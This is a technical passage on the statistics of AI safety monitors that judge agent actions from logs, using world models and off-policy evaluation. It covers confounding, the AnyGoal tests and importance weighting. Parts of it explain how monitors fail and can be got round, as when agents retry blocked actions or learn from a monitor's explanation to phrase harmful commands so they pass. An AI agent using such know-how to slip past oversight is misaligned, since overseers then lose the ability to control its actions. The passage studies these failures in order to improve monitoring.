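Confounding by indication can make a dangerous action look safe. Suppose a company's logs contain 1,000 deletions of old tables. An engineer checked that a usable backup existed before 950 of them, and none of those did harm. Nobody checked before the other 50, and 30 of those (60%) did harm. The logs record the deletions and the harm but not the checks.

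A predictor that fits these logs well will estimate the risk of a deletion at

30 / 1,000 = 3%.

This rate is correct for the engineers. But an agent that never checks for backups resembles the 50 careless cases, so its risk is 60%. A gate with a 5% threshold would let all of its deletions through. The company would expect 3 harmful deletions per 100 and get about 60.

The 60% figure depends on the agent deleting the same sort of tables as the engineers who did not check. If the engineers skipped the check mainly for tables that looked unimportant, the agent could do more harm. If they skipped it mainly in emergencies, when other things were also going wrong, the agent might do less.

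### A false alarm: emergency restarts

The bias can also make a helpful action look dangerous. Suppose operators carry out an emergency restart only when a service is already failing, and the restart lowers the chance of a complete breakdown from 70% to 40%. The rate in ordinary running, without restarts, is 2%, so restarts look harmful by comparison.

If the logs do not record the state of the service before the restart, a predictor will associate restarts with a 40% breakdown rate and no restart with a rate of roughly 2%. Restarting then appears to raise the risk by 38 percentage points, when it actually lowers it by 30. A monitor that relied on this comparison would block an agent trying to save a failing service.

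Recording the state of the service corrects the comparison, but a gate with a fixed threshold would still block the restart, because a 40% risk is far above any sensible limit. The gate also needs to compare this risk with the risk of doing nothing. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues designed a guardrail that does this.

*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar case in medicine, in which a system learned from hospital records how to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It recommended less aggressive treatment for the most severe cases. Its developers thought this was because the data contained too few severe cases. Other researchers pointed out that doctors had treated the severe cases aggressively, and that these patients still scored badly because the scoring system penalised organ failure. The records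 contained no untreated severe cases, so the system could not learn that withholding treatment might have been worse.

### Correcting for recorded reasons

If the log contains every reason that influenced both the action and the outcome, the bias can be removed. Let x stand for these reasons. Then

P(harm | s, do(a)) = Σ P(harm | s, a, x) × P(x | s), summed over all values of x.

This is the *adjustment formula*. It has the same form as the earlier formula with the unrecorded circumstances z, but every term can now be estimated from the log. It follows from two facts. First, the reasons x were in place before the action, so forcing the action does not change how common they are, and the weights are P(x | s). Second, among cases with the same s and x, nothing else that influenced the choice has any bearing on the outcome, so the recorded actions are as informative as an experiment.

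Suppose that in another company, half of the old tables have a backup, and the log records which ones. Engineers delete 90% of the tables with a backup, never with any harm. They delete 10% of the tables without one, and half of these deletions do harm. Out of 1,000 tables they delete 450 + 50 = 500, and 25 of the deletions are harmful, which gives a raw rate of 5%. The adjustment formula gives

0 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%.

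This is the risk for an agent that deletes old tables without information about whether they have a backup. If the monitor detects that a particular table has no backup, it can skip the sum and use the 50% rate for tables without one.

When x is something the engineers did rather than a fact about the table, the right weights are the agent's own. In the example with 1,000 deletions, x is whether somebody checked for a backup, and how often that happens depends on who is acting. An agent that never checks has a risk of 60%, and one that checks half the time, as carefully as the engineers did, has a risk of 30%.

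Grobbee and Hoes say that this kind of correction requires researchers to know all the relevant reasons, measure them precisely and have enough cases. They accept that it could in theory remove the bias completely, but they think nobody can measure everything that influences a doctor. Sjoding and colleagues' simulation shows how much precision matters, because their scores contained the right information with random errors added. There are also too few deletions. Even if the company starts to record the checks, it has only 50 deletions without a check, so the true rate of harm could be anywhere between about 46% and 74%.

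The formula also requires overlap for every value of x. If operators in the restart example restart every failing service, the logs contain no failing service that they left alone, so the 70% never appears. Recording more reasons can make this worse, because it divides the log into smaller groups in which everyone may have made the same choice.

When untreated cases are missing, researchers often compare two treatments that doctors give for the same reason. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* lists such "active-comparator" designs among the standard remedies. A company could compare restarts with another emergency measure, such as moving users to a spare server. This would show which measure works better on failing services, but not whether either is better than waiting.

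### Do an agent's logs contain all its reasons?

A good reply to much of this argument is that a company can store everything an AI agent has to go on. A hospital record leaves out most of what the doctor was thinking. *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement*, a guideline for drug studies, notes that confounding by indication is hard to assess because the expected course of the illness is a judgement in one professional's mind. An AI agent has no such private knowledge of the case, since all its information is in its input.

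This reply can be exactly right for logs that an agent produced by itself. At each step, a language model uses its input to calculate a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software picks one at random according to these probabilities. The input includes the instructions, the earlier messages and the results of earlier commands. If the same model receives identical inputs in two sessions, only the random pick can lead to different actions, and this pick doesn't depend on whether a backup exists. The stored input can therefore serve as x in the adjustment formula, even if the company doesn't know why the agent chose the deletion and the agent's written reasoning is incomplete or misleading.

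The condition is strict, though, because the company must store the entire input, including any files, images and notes from earlier sessions. If it shortens old logs to save space or removes passages to protect privacy, the missing parts may include the reason for an action. If it used different versions of the model for different jobs, it must also record which version was running.

The reply fails for records of human work, such as the engineers' deletions, because a log of commands leaves out what people discussed or remembered. It can also fail for an agent's actions if a person has to approve them. Suppose an agent sees identical information about two tables and proposes to delete both. An engineer who knows that only one has a backup approves that deletion and rejects the other. The log of completed deletions then contains only the harmless one, even though the company stored everything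 the agent saw.

Other software can have the same effect as the engineer. A database tool might cancel any deletion attempted while another program is connected to the table. The deletions that go through will mostly be of tables that nobody is using, so the recorded rate of harm will be low. If the company later moves the agent to a database without this tool, the low rate will no longer apply. Correcting for such tools requires a log of what they did and the information they used.

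A monitor can also be wrong because users know something the log omits, even when the log fully records the agent's own choice. Suppose that users who type "delete the old invoice table" have nearly always made a copy first. The predictor will correctly learn that deletions after this request are safe. If another AI agent later sends the same words without having made a copy, the monitor's input looks the same but the risk is much higher. The adjustment formula still gives the correct risk for sessions like those in the log, but the monitor now has to judge sessions of a different kind.

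Even a complete log helps only if the predictor uses the relevant parts of it. An agent's input can run to hundreds of pages, and almost no two inputs are the same, so the predictor has to work from a summary. If the summary leaves out the line in which an earlier command confirmed the backup, the confounding returns. A company that suspects important reasons are missing can calculate how strong their influence would have to be to change its conclusion. Statisticians call this a sensitivity analysis.

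The reply is therefore strongest for routine actions, which agents carry out by the thousand without supervision. It is probably weakest for rare and dangerous actions, because companies have good reason to reserve these for people or require human approval. Many of the available records will then be of actions that people chose or approved using knowledge no agent had.

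## What world models predict where data are thin

A neural network returns a prediction for any input, including an action that never appears in its training data. An estimated 2% risk of harm looks the same whether it is based on a thousand similar records or none. World models produce more than a single number, often a picture or a page of text, but their mistakes can be just as hard to see.

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a world model on video from 200 simulated tasks, mostly games and robot exercises. They found that hallucinations, which are predictions that look plausible but are wrong, occurred mostly where the data held few examples. Given an unfamiliar maze, a model can place the agent and the goal correctly but draw the walls of a different maze from its training data. In the video game Pong, it can show the ball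 jumping back into play after a point. A world model trained on ordinary software work may likewise predict an ordinary result where it has little data, such as a command that succeeds and programs that keep running.

*MEND* (2026) separates predicted states that no action could bring about, such as an object appearing from nowhere, from states that a different action would have brought about. A check for impossible states can catch only the first kind. It would miss a wrong prediction that a table will still exist after a deletion command, because a database containing that table is possible.

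### How a model can come to ignore the action

Nam, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyGoal*, explain how a model can learn to make this kind of mistake. Let P(s′ | s, a) be the true probability of the next state s′. If we average it over the actions that the logging policy takes, we get

P₀(s′ | s) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × π₀(a | s), summed over all actions.

This describes what usually happens next in situation s, and it does not depend on any particular action. Now suppose that the logging policy acts with a clear purpose and always takes the same action a* in a given situation. Only one term of the sum remains:

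P₀(s′ | s) = P(s′ | s, a*).

A model that outputs P₀(s′ | s) whatever action it receives then makes no avoidable error on the log. A model that has learned the effect of every action has the same training error, but the first model is useless for judging a new action.

The problem can be nearly as bad if the logging policy takes an action only rarely, because mistakes on those few records hardly affect the average error. Suppose engineers who find an unused table leave it alone 999 times in 1,000 and delete it once. A model that always predicts "the table is still there" is right for 99.9% of these records but wrong about every deletion, and deletions are the cases a monitor needs it for.

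Nam and colleagues also show how to detect such a model. If two actions have different effects in the same situation, a model that predicts the same effect for both must be wrong about at least one. A test should therefore pair familiar situations with familiar actions that the logging policy did not take in them.

### The AnyGoal tests

*AnyGoal* is a set of tests of this sort. It starts from four standard simulated tasks:

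- In TwoRoom, an agent moves through a narrow gap between two rooms.
- In Push-T, it pushes a T-shaped block into a target position.
- In Insert-Peg, a robot arm puts a peg into a slot.
- In Cube, a robot picks up a cube and moves it.

Models learn only from recordings of these four tasks. Nam and colleagues then test them on eight variants with the same physics but different goals. In Push-T, for example, an agent far from the block nearly always moves towards it, so a model could predict this movement without using the action. In the variant Avoid-T, the agent has to steer around the block. For each variant, Nam and colleagues check that every position, angle and action is individually within the range of the training data, so that only the combinations are unusual.

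They tested five world models that work from images and three simpler predictors that receive the true positions and angles, which made it possible to separate mistakes about what an action does from mistakes in reading an image. For each model, they measured prediction error and how often a planner using the model reached its goal. The planner tries 300 sequences of actions, keeps the 30 that the model rates best, tries new sequences similar to those, and repeats this for 30 rounds.

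The table gives results for one predictor with access to the true state and for LeWorldModel, one of the image-based models. Each error is a multiple of that predictor's error on the original task.

| Task | Type | Error, true state | Planning success, true state | Planning success, LeWorldModel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | original | 1 | 100% | 89% |
| TR-Route | free movement | 0.05 | 100% | 81% |
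| Push-T | original | 1 | 93% | 85% |
| Avoid-T | free movement | 1.2 | 100% | 27% |
| Push-T Antigoal | contact | 52 | 81% | 57% |
| Stack-T | contact | 476 | 71% | 46% |
| Insert-Peg | original | 1 | 74% | 27% |
| Avoid-Peg | free movement | 1.5 | 92% | 28% |
| Extract-Peg | contact | 54 | 17% | 6% |
| Cube | original | 1 | 30% | 31% |
| Cube-Hop | free movement | 14 | 95% | 7% |
| Cube-Diagonal | contact | 940 | 19% | 27% |

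Planning with the true state worked at least as well as on the original task whenever the agent only had to move freely, but it did worse in all four variants where the agent had to handle an object. Pulling a peg out of a slot uses the same arm, peg and slot as putting it in, yet the success rate fell from 74% for insertion to 17% for removal.

The largest multiples can be misleading because the errors on the original tasks were tiny. In Cube-Diagonal, where the robot grips the cube by opposite edges, the error of the predictor in the table rose 940-fold. Another predictor's error fell by 42%, but it was about 900 times larger on the original task. On Cube-Diagonal, the two errors were similar, roughly 0.05 and 0.03.

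Planning can also succeed with poor predictions. In Cube-Hop, prediction error rose 14-fold, but planning still reached the goal 95% of the time because many paths lead there. A monitor has less room for such errors because it must judge the specific action the agent proposes.

### Do these models really ignore actions?

Nam and colleagues kept the situation fixed, replaced the recorded action with each of nine others, and measured how much LeWorldModel's internal state changed. It changed less in situations where the recorded behaviour followed a narrow pattern, such as when the agent nearly always headed for the block. In a similar test, Hansen and Wang shuffle the actions between records. If the prediction error hardly rises, the model makes little use of the action. An average over all records can hide the problem, though, because a model may use the action in most situations but not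 in a few.

The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Nam and colleagues point out that a weaker response to the action does not always mean a wrong prediction. The predictors given the true state learned from the same one-sided behaviour and still did very well on Avoid-T, so they must have been using the action there. Much of LeWorldModel's failure on that task must therefore come from how it represents images. The failures with objects may come from modelling contact between them poorly, which could happen even if a model used the action fully.

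Nam and colleagues also describe conditions under which unfamiliar combinations are harmless. Each part of the next state may depend on only a few features of the situation and the action. A model that has learned these relationships correctly can then predict the result of a new combination, provided the relevant features take familiar values. Free movement nearly meets these conditions, because a step to the left has much the same effect everywhere. Contact meets them less well, because the effect of a push depends on where the block is and how it is turned. Deleting a database table is similar to contact when other programs may be using the table.

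### Language models as world models

Agents that use computers work mostly with text, so their world models are often language models that predict what the computer will return after each command. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested such models in five text environments, including a simulated household (ALFWorld), a set of science exercises (SciWorld) and an online shop (WebShop). They used the language model GPT-4o as the agent, recorded tens of thousands of sessions in most of these environments, and trained two small open models on the records.

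One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, predicted the next response word for word in 99.9% of cases in ALFWorld and 79% in WebShop. Larger models without this training did much worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5, given three examples, reached 77% in ALFWorld and 57% in WebShop. Models newer than these 2025 ones may do better, but the gap suggests that general knowledge did not make up for a lack of records from the particular environment.

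Li and colleagues then let various agents carry out whole tasks inside the world model and replayed their actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate on replay by the agent's success rate when it worked directly in the real environment. A ratio of 1 means the two success rates were equal. The average was 0.96 in ALFWorld but 0.67 in WebShop, where the model had to generate search results itself. When they supplied real search results at the start, GPT-4o's ratio in WebShop rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

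The ratio also depended on the agent. For GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, it was 0.70 in SciWorld and 0.16 in WebShop. Li and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini behaving in ways that GPT-4o, which produced the training data, would not have. They call GPT-4o's sessions expert trajectories, although it solved only 35% of the SciWorld tasks and the records included its failures.

If narrow training data were the cause, more varied data should help. The researchers trained one world model on 4,000 SciWorld sessions from GPT-4o, and another on 1,000 sessions from each of four agents. They then tested both with four agents that had contributed to neither:

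| Agent | Ratio, GPT-4o data only | Ratio, data from four agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 1.06 | 1.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.92 | 0.82 |

The average rose from 0.83 to 0.91, but most of the gain came from GPT-4o-mini, which solved few tasks under any conditions. Its success rate on replay went from 6% to 10%. Across all four agents, the success rate on replay hardly changed, at 33.3% and 33.7%. Varied behaviour seems to help most with agents that act very differently from the one in the logs, which is the case that matters for rare actions. However, this experiment is weak evidence for a general rule.

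### Checking a purchase before making it

Li and colleagues also used a world model as a simple monitor in WebShop, where a purchase is final and ends the session. Before each purchase, the world model predicted whether buying the item would complete the task. The agent bought the item if the model predicted success and kept shopping otherwise. The researchers varied the maximum number of checks per session.

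| Agent | No checks | 2 | 4 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29% | 32% | 34% | 35% | 37% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 18% | 33% | 27% | 29% | 26% |
| GPT-5 | 51% | 53% | 54% | 53% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61% | 62% | 65% | 64% | 62% |

Checking raised the success rate of all seven agents at every setting, but most of them did worse with 50 checks than with a smaller number. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checks change the agent's behaviour and lead it into situations that the training data do not cover. Another possible explanation is that an agent with many attempts eventually finds a wrong purchase that the model approves. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

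These purchases were irreversible, but they were common in the training data because the aim of every WebShop session is to buy something. The result is good evidence that a world model can guard an irreversible action when its training data contain many examples of that action, but it provides little evidence about actions with only a handful of records.

### How errors grow over several steps

The harm from a deleted table may appear only at the end of the month, when the billing program runs. To foresee it, a world model has to predict a long series of states, each from its own previous prediction. If each prediction is correct with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance that 50 in a row are correct is

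0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%.

Multiplying accuracy across steps can give too pessimistic an estimate, because many errors do not matter, such as a wrong word in a product description. At 79% accuracy per step, a world model for WebShop would get five steps in a row exactly right only 31% of the time. Yet on replay, the agents' average success rate was still about two thirds of what they achieved in the real shop.

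For errors that have a size, we can describe the growth more precisely. Let e be the error so far, and suppose that each step multiplies it by a factor L and adds a new error ε:

new error = L × e + ε.

After ten steps the total is 10ε if L is 1. If L is 0.8, old errors fade and the total stays below 5ε. If L is 1.2, it reaches about 26ε. A robot that moves freely may have an L near 1, while a ball balanced on a ridge has a much larger one, because a slight error in its estimated position can change which way the model predicts it will fall.

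In tests by Nam and colleagues, LeWorldModel's average squared error on the original Push-T task grew 22-fold from a single prediction to a chain of five. The typical distance from the truth therefore grew nearly fivefold, about as expected if errors added up.

Error can grow faster when an early mistake takes the model into unfamiliar territory, because ε then increases. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) saw this in a simulated maze in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*. One agent moved through the maze and continually used the results to correct its world model. Two others learned from the first agent's records and could not collect their own. Only the first agent reached the goal. The other two made bad predictions that led to bad moves, which took them to less familiar places where their predictions were worse. The median location on the first agent's final path appeared 650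 times in the training records, compared with 54.5 and 37 times for the other two.

Chen and colleagues found similar declines across many of their 31 tasks. The world model was sometimes only part of the cause. Agents that learned from records still performed somewhat worse when they were given the same world model as the first agent throughout training. Records that included deliberate exploration reduced the problem, but expert demonstrations alone were not enough.

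A monitor can avoid long chains of predictions by predicting harm directly from the situation and the action. But it then needs records that connect deletions to harm weeks later, and companies may have even fewer of those than records of deletions.

### How search selects the model's mistakes

A planner favours actions that the model overrates, as the example by Delgrange and colleagues showed. A simple calculation shows how strongly this can bias the planner towards unfamiliar actions.

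Suppose that 100 actions are equally good and a model rates each with a random error that has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest-rated action will be overrated by about 2.5 on average. Now suppose that 10 of the actions are unfamiliar, and their errors have a standard deviation of 3. The highest rating among the 90 familiar actions will still be about 2.5 too high on average, but the highest among the unfamiliar ones will be about 4.6 too high. An agent that picks the highest-rated action will therefore usually pick an unfamiliar one, even though it is no better than the others.

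Retrying after a block has a similar effect. If a monitor has a 10% chance of missing a harmful action, and an agent makes five harmful attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

To keep this at 10% over five attempts, the monitor would need a miss rate of about 2% per attempt.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, which they often are not. If the agent only rewords the same command, a monitor that detected the danger once will probably detect it again, and the total stays closer to 10%. If the monitor explains why it blocked an action, as the one in *OSGuard* does, an agent may learn how to phrase a harmful action so that it passes, and the total can exceed 41%. The explanation can also lead the agent to retry safely, as intended, for example by making a backup first.

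The share of approved actions that are harmful depends on what the agent proposes. Suppose the monitor approves 10% of harmful actions and 95% of harmless ones. If half of the proposals are harmful, harmful actions make up 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.475), or about 10%, of those approved. If nine in ten proposals are harmful, the figure is about 49%. If the task cannot be completed safely, every approved action is a mistake by the monitor. An agent that keeps trying can get harmful actions approved this way without intending to deceive the monitor.

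### A theorem about imperfect models

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) asks whether a model can be wrong in places and still never mislead a planner. It compares *policies*, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation. Let J_true(π) be the average total reward that policy π earns in the real environment, with later rewards counting less, and let J_model(π) be the total that the world model predicts. The model is *exploitable* if there are two policies π and π′ for which

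J_true(π) > J_true(π′) but J_model(π′) > J_model(π).

The model ranks the actions in the wrong order. For example, it might rate "delete unused tables" above "archive unused tables" when archiving is better.

The main theorem applies to any set of policies that contains some policy and all small variations of it. If some policies in the set differ in value according to the model, some differ in value in reality, and the two rankings are not identical, then the model is exploitable. It must rank at least one pair of policies in the wrong order, so its errors cannot be limited to treating unequal policies as equal.

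The proof compares how the true and predicted totals change as the policy changes. At any policy, each total has a direction of change that raises it fastest. If these directions differ anywhere, some small change of policy raises one total and lowers the other, which gives a reversed pair. If they agree everywhere, the two rankings must be identical. This last step is the hard one to prove, and it relies on the total reward being a ratio of polynomials in the policy's action probabilities.

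The result also holds if we consider only policies that are close to the best, or only those that nearly always take one action in each situation. It applies to environments with finitely many states and actions. It guarantees that a reversed pair exists, but not that a planner will find it, and the difference in reward may be negligible.

For this reason the paper also considers only reversals in which both differences exceed a tolerance ε. Let δ be the largest error in the model's next-state probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, over all situations and actions. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, no such reversal is possible as long as the planning horizon is at most

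H = ½ × [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

The horizon here is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, and corresponds roughly to the number of steps that count. With a tolerance of 1, the most that a single step can earn, the formula gives:

| Largest error δ | Safe horizon H |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 101 steps |
| 0.01 | 11 steps |
| 1 | 2 steps |

Since δ is the worst error over all actions, a single action can determine it. A model that is nearly perfect on everything in the logs but completely wrong about one command has a δ of 1, and the guarantee then covers only two steps. The guarantee is a worst-case limit, so longer plans that avoid that command may still be safe.

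The theorem applies to an agent that uses a world model to search for the plan with the least predicted harm. It does not apply directly to a gate that compares one action's predicted harm with a fixed threshold, because such a gate does not rank policies.

### Does a stronger search exploit more errors?

Experimental results differ on how much planners exploit their models. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of searching. One tries many random sequences of actions and refines the best, like the planner in the *AnyGoal* tests. The other uses the model's gradient, which shows how to change each action slightly to improve the predicted result.

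The researchers tested plans in a simulated maze and measured how much further from its goal each one ended up than the model had predicted. There was almost no gap for plans found by random sampling, but for plans found using gradients the gap grew as the search went on, because the plans kept improving according to the model but not in the simulator.

More data from the places the planner visited did not reliably help. Agrawal and colleagues ran the gradient planner's actions in the simulator and added the results to the training data. Success in the maze rose from 68% to 88%, but success on two other tasks did not change. They got better results by training the model on slightly altered situations and actions, chosen to make its error as large as possible. Success in the maze then reached 98%, compared with 92% for random sampling. They conclude that part of the problem was how erratically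 the predictions changed from one action to the next. This is some evidence against Hansen and Wang's view that hallucination is essentially a lack of data, although the two studies measured different things.

Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, found no extra exploitation of a learned world model by a gradient-based planner. A simulated robot had to reach a series of goals without touching any hazards, using a world model trained only on recorded data. The planner first drew a modest number of random plans, then used gradients to improve the best starting point. Younger compared the reward the model predicted for each plan with the reward the robot then received.

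The model was too optimistic with every planner, by about 2 points when planning ten steps ahead and about 2.5 points when planning 30. These errors are large, since the robot averaged only 1.3 to 2.3 points per episode with this planner on the easier of two tasks. But the planner with gradients was no more affected than those that relied on sampling alone. At 30 steps, its overestimate was at most 0.05 points larger than theirs, which could easily be due to chance.

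This result contradicts the idea that gradients always make exploitation worse. The sampling planners also search for plans that the model rates highly, so the result does not rule out selection. Some of the optimism also arose because Younger fitted part of the reward estimate to better-than-average outcomes.

The two studies may disagree because their designs differ. Younger limited how sharply the model's predictions could change, which has a similar purpose to the extra training by Agrawal and colleagues. Younger's planner also started from a sampled plan. A version that used gradients without a sampled starting plan broke the safety rule in 58% of episodes, compared with 21% for the planner that had one, and it was the most optimistic of the planners at 20 and 30 steps.

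Younger's safety check, which used a learned estimate of the distance to the nearest hazard, worked well even though the reward predictions were poor. The robot touched a hazard within the planned number of steps in about 1 in 2,500 cases when the plan passed the check, and in about 1 in 30 when it failed. For each planner, between 93% and 98% of all violations came after a plan had failed the check and the robot had carried on because there was no safe fallback.

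The data were unusually good for this purpose because the robot's sensors measured the distance to hazards directly and violations were common. On the harder task, only 329 of 3,442 recorded runs lasted their full length without a violation, so the model had thousands of examples of the event it was supposed to predict.

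## Off-policy evaluation: estimating untried behaviour from logs

*Off-policy evaluation* means using logs of past behaviour to estimate how a different way of acting would have turned out. A hospital might want to know how many patients would have survived under a new treatment rule, or a company how often a new coding agent would have caused harm, before anyone tries either. A monitor faces the smallest version of this problem, because it has to use records of other behaviour to estimate how one action would turn out. Researchers have long tested these methods on hospital records, which are a difficult case.

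Let q(s, a) be the true probability of harm if somebody takes action a in situation s. The new agent's overall rate of harm is then

V(π) = Σ P(s) × π(a | s) × q(s, a), summed over all situations and actions.

If there is only one situation and the agent always takes the same action in it, V(π) equals q(s, a), the number that a gate compares with its threshold.

### Importance weighting

The simplest estimator reweights the log until it resembles one that the new agent might have produced. Each record gets an *importance weight*, the probability of its action under the new policy divided by the probability under the logging policy:

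wᵢ = π(aᵢ | sᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | sᵢ).

The estimated rate of harm is (1/n) Σ wᵢ × yᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 if logged action i caused harm and 0 otherwise, and the weight wᵢ is π/π₀, the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the logging policy. The estimate is correct on average because the logging policy takes an action with probability π₀, and π₀ × (π/π₀) = π. The method needs no model of consequences, but it requires accurate probabilities and a logging policy that has some chance of taking every action the new policy might take.

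Suppose a log contains 1,000 decisions about unused tables. Engineers deleted 10 of the tables and archived 990, and a new agent would delete half of them. Each deletion then has a weight of 0.5/0.01 = 50, and each archived table has a weight of about 0.5, so the ten deletions make up half of the total weight. If archiving never does harm, the new agent's estimated rate of harm is 5% if one of the logged deletions was harmful and 10% if two were.

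A monitor that judges the deletion itself in effect evaluates the policy "always delete". Each deletion now has a weight of 100, every other record has a weight of 0, and the estimate is the share of the ten deletions that did harm. For a single action, importance weighting therefore just counts matching records. It uses no information from similar actions, and it has no records to count if the log contains no deletions.

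The plain estimate of a probability can also exceed 100%. If chance had produced 12 deletions instead of 10, all harmful, the estimated probability of harm would be 120%. Many researchers therefore divide by the sum of the weights rather than by n, which keeps the result within the range of recorded outcomes. This version, *weighted importance sampling*, has a small bias that disappears as the log grows.

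### The direct method

The *direct method* fits a consequence predictor f to the log and applies it to the actions that the new agent would take:

(1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | sᵢ) × f(sᵢ, a).

For a single action, this estimate is f(s, a), so a monitor built on a consequence predictor already uses the direct method. The estimates vary less than weighted ones because no record gets a very large weight and f can use data from similar actions. But the formula does not correct errors in f.

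*Fitted Q evaluation* extends the idea to a series of actions. It trains a function Q(s, a) to predict the total future reward if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the new policy. The training target for each record is the reward at that step plus the predicted Q at the next step, with the new policy choosing the next action. Another extension is to run the new policy inside a learned world model and average the results.

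### The doubly robust estimator

The *doubly robust* estimator starts with the direct method and uses the weighted records to correct it:

(1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a | sᵢ) × f(sᵢ, a) + wᵢ × (yᵢ − f(sᵢ, aᵢ)) ].

The last term is the predictor's error on a record, multiplied by the record's weight. If f is correct, these errors average zero whatever the weights are. If the propensities are correct and there is overlap, the weighted errors measure, on average, how far f is off, so adding them corrects the estimate. The estimate is therefore right on average if either f or the propensities are correct, given overlap in the second case.

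Without overlap the second route fails. On a long log, the average correction in situation s is

Σ π₀(a | s) × [π(a | s)/π₀(a | s)] × [q(s, a) − f(s, a)] = Σ π(a | s) × [q(s, a) − f(s, a)],

summed only over actions that the logging policy takes. Adding this to the direct estimate replaces f by q for those actions and leaves f in place for all the others:

Σ π × q over actions in the support + Σ π × f over actions outside it.

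For example, engineers always archive the invoice table, and a new agent would archive it 80% of the time and delete it 20% of the time. The true risk is 3% for archiving and 60% for deletion, but the predictor gives 1% and 2%. The doubly robust estimate approaches 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 2% = 2.8%, while the true rate is 14.4%, because the method corrects the predictor's error for archiving but not for deletion. If a monitor evaluates only the deletion, every weight is 0 and the estimate is exactly the predictor's 2%. The company would have to accept a range of possible values or test the deletion under controlled conditions.

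None of these estimators removes confounding by indication either. In the earlier example of 1,000 deletions, engineers had usually checked for a backup without recording that they had done so. All of the estimators would give a risk of 3%, although the risk is 60% for an agent that never checks.

### Effective sample size

When a few records have large weights, the estimate depends mostly on them. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted records that would carry as much information:

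(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

If all n weights are equal, the result is n. With 99 weights of 1 and one of 100, it is

199² / (99 + 10,000) ≈ 3.9.

One record carries half of the total weight, so the 100 records have an effective sample size of about four. In the example of the unused tables, the effective sample size is about 40 out of 1,000 for the agent that deletes half of the tables, and 10 for the policy "always delete".

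*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), which evaluates drug treatment after strokes, cites a recommendation that the effective sample be at least 10% of the full sample. For one of its learned policies, the effective sample was 93.6 out of 44,894 patients, or 0.21%, and the largest weight was almost a million billion.

The effective sample can be large even when the log doesn't cover all of the new agent's actions. In the invoice example, every record shows a table being archived, so every weight is 0.8/1 = 0.8. Because the weights are equal, the effective sample is the whole log, even though the log contains no deletions. The gap shows up in the average weight, which would be close to 1 with full overlap. The missing 0.2 is the share of the new agent's actions that fall outside the support.

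### Weights over many steps

Over a whole session, the weight is the product of the ratios at each step:

W = w₁ × w₂ × … × w_H.

If the new policy is twice as likely as the logging policy to take each recorded action, the weight is 2 after one step and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 after ten. Suppose the logging policy picks between two actions with equal probability at every step and the new policy always takes the first. Only about one session in 1,024 matches the new policy for ten steps, so a log of 10,000 sessions contains about ten useful ones.

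Small differences between policies also compound. If the new policy takes the first of two actions 60% of the time at each step instead of 50%, the probability ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, and their average square is 1.04. The effective share of the log after H steps is about 1/1.04ᴴ, or 14% after 50 steps and 0.04% after 200. With 10,000 logged sessions of 200 steps, the effective sample is about four sessions.

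A monitor avoids this growth if the harm follows directly from the action it is judging, but not if the harm depends on what the agent does next, such as whether it restores a deleted table before the billing program runs.

Evaluating each step separately also keeps the weights small. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) did this with a language model that gave seven users advice based on their health data. The study compared rules for when the model should use tools such as web search. It capped ratios at 50, which affected at most 0.29% of them. The method ignores effects on later turns, and seven users are too few for firm conclusions, but the results show how an average can hide harm. Always using a tool had the best average score, but for users with low health literacy but high confidence in their own abilities, its estimated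 results were worse than using no tools.

### The AI Clinician

*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known attempt to improve on doctors by learning from their records. Every four hours, the AI Clinician recommends one of 25 actions, each combining one of five doses of intravenous fluid with one of five doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers trained it on records from one Boston hospital and tested it on 79,073 intensive care stays in 128 other hospitals.

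Komorowski and colleagues scored survival as +100 and death as −100, with a small discount for each four-hour step. Using weighted importance sampling, they estimated the value of the doctors' treatment at 56.9 and the AI Clinician's at 84.5. They concluded that the AI Clinician's treatment choices were "on average reliably higher" in value than those of human clinicians. They also found that death rates were lowest among patients whose doctors had happened to give the doses it recommended.

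A value of 84.5 is suspiciously high because, taken literally, it implies that the AI Clinician would have prevented almost every death. About 16% of the test patients died in hospital, so the average score without discounting was 67. Discounting reduced the doctors' score to 56.9, which is 85% of that. With the same discount, a policy under which every patient survived would score about 85.

The weights help explain how such a number can arise. For the evaluation, the researchers softened the AI Clinician's policy to choose its preferred action 99% of the time and another action 1% of the time. If that 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 actions, then for the same propensity, a single disagreement between the doctor and the system makes a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller than an agreement would. The estimate then depends on the few patients whose doctors agreed with the system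 at nearly every step.

### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

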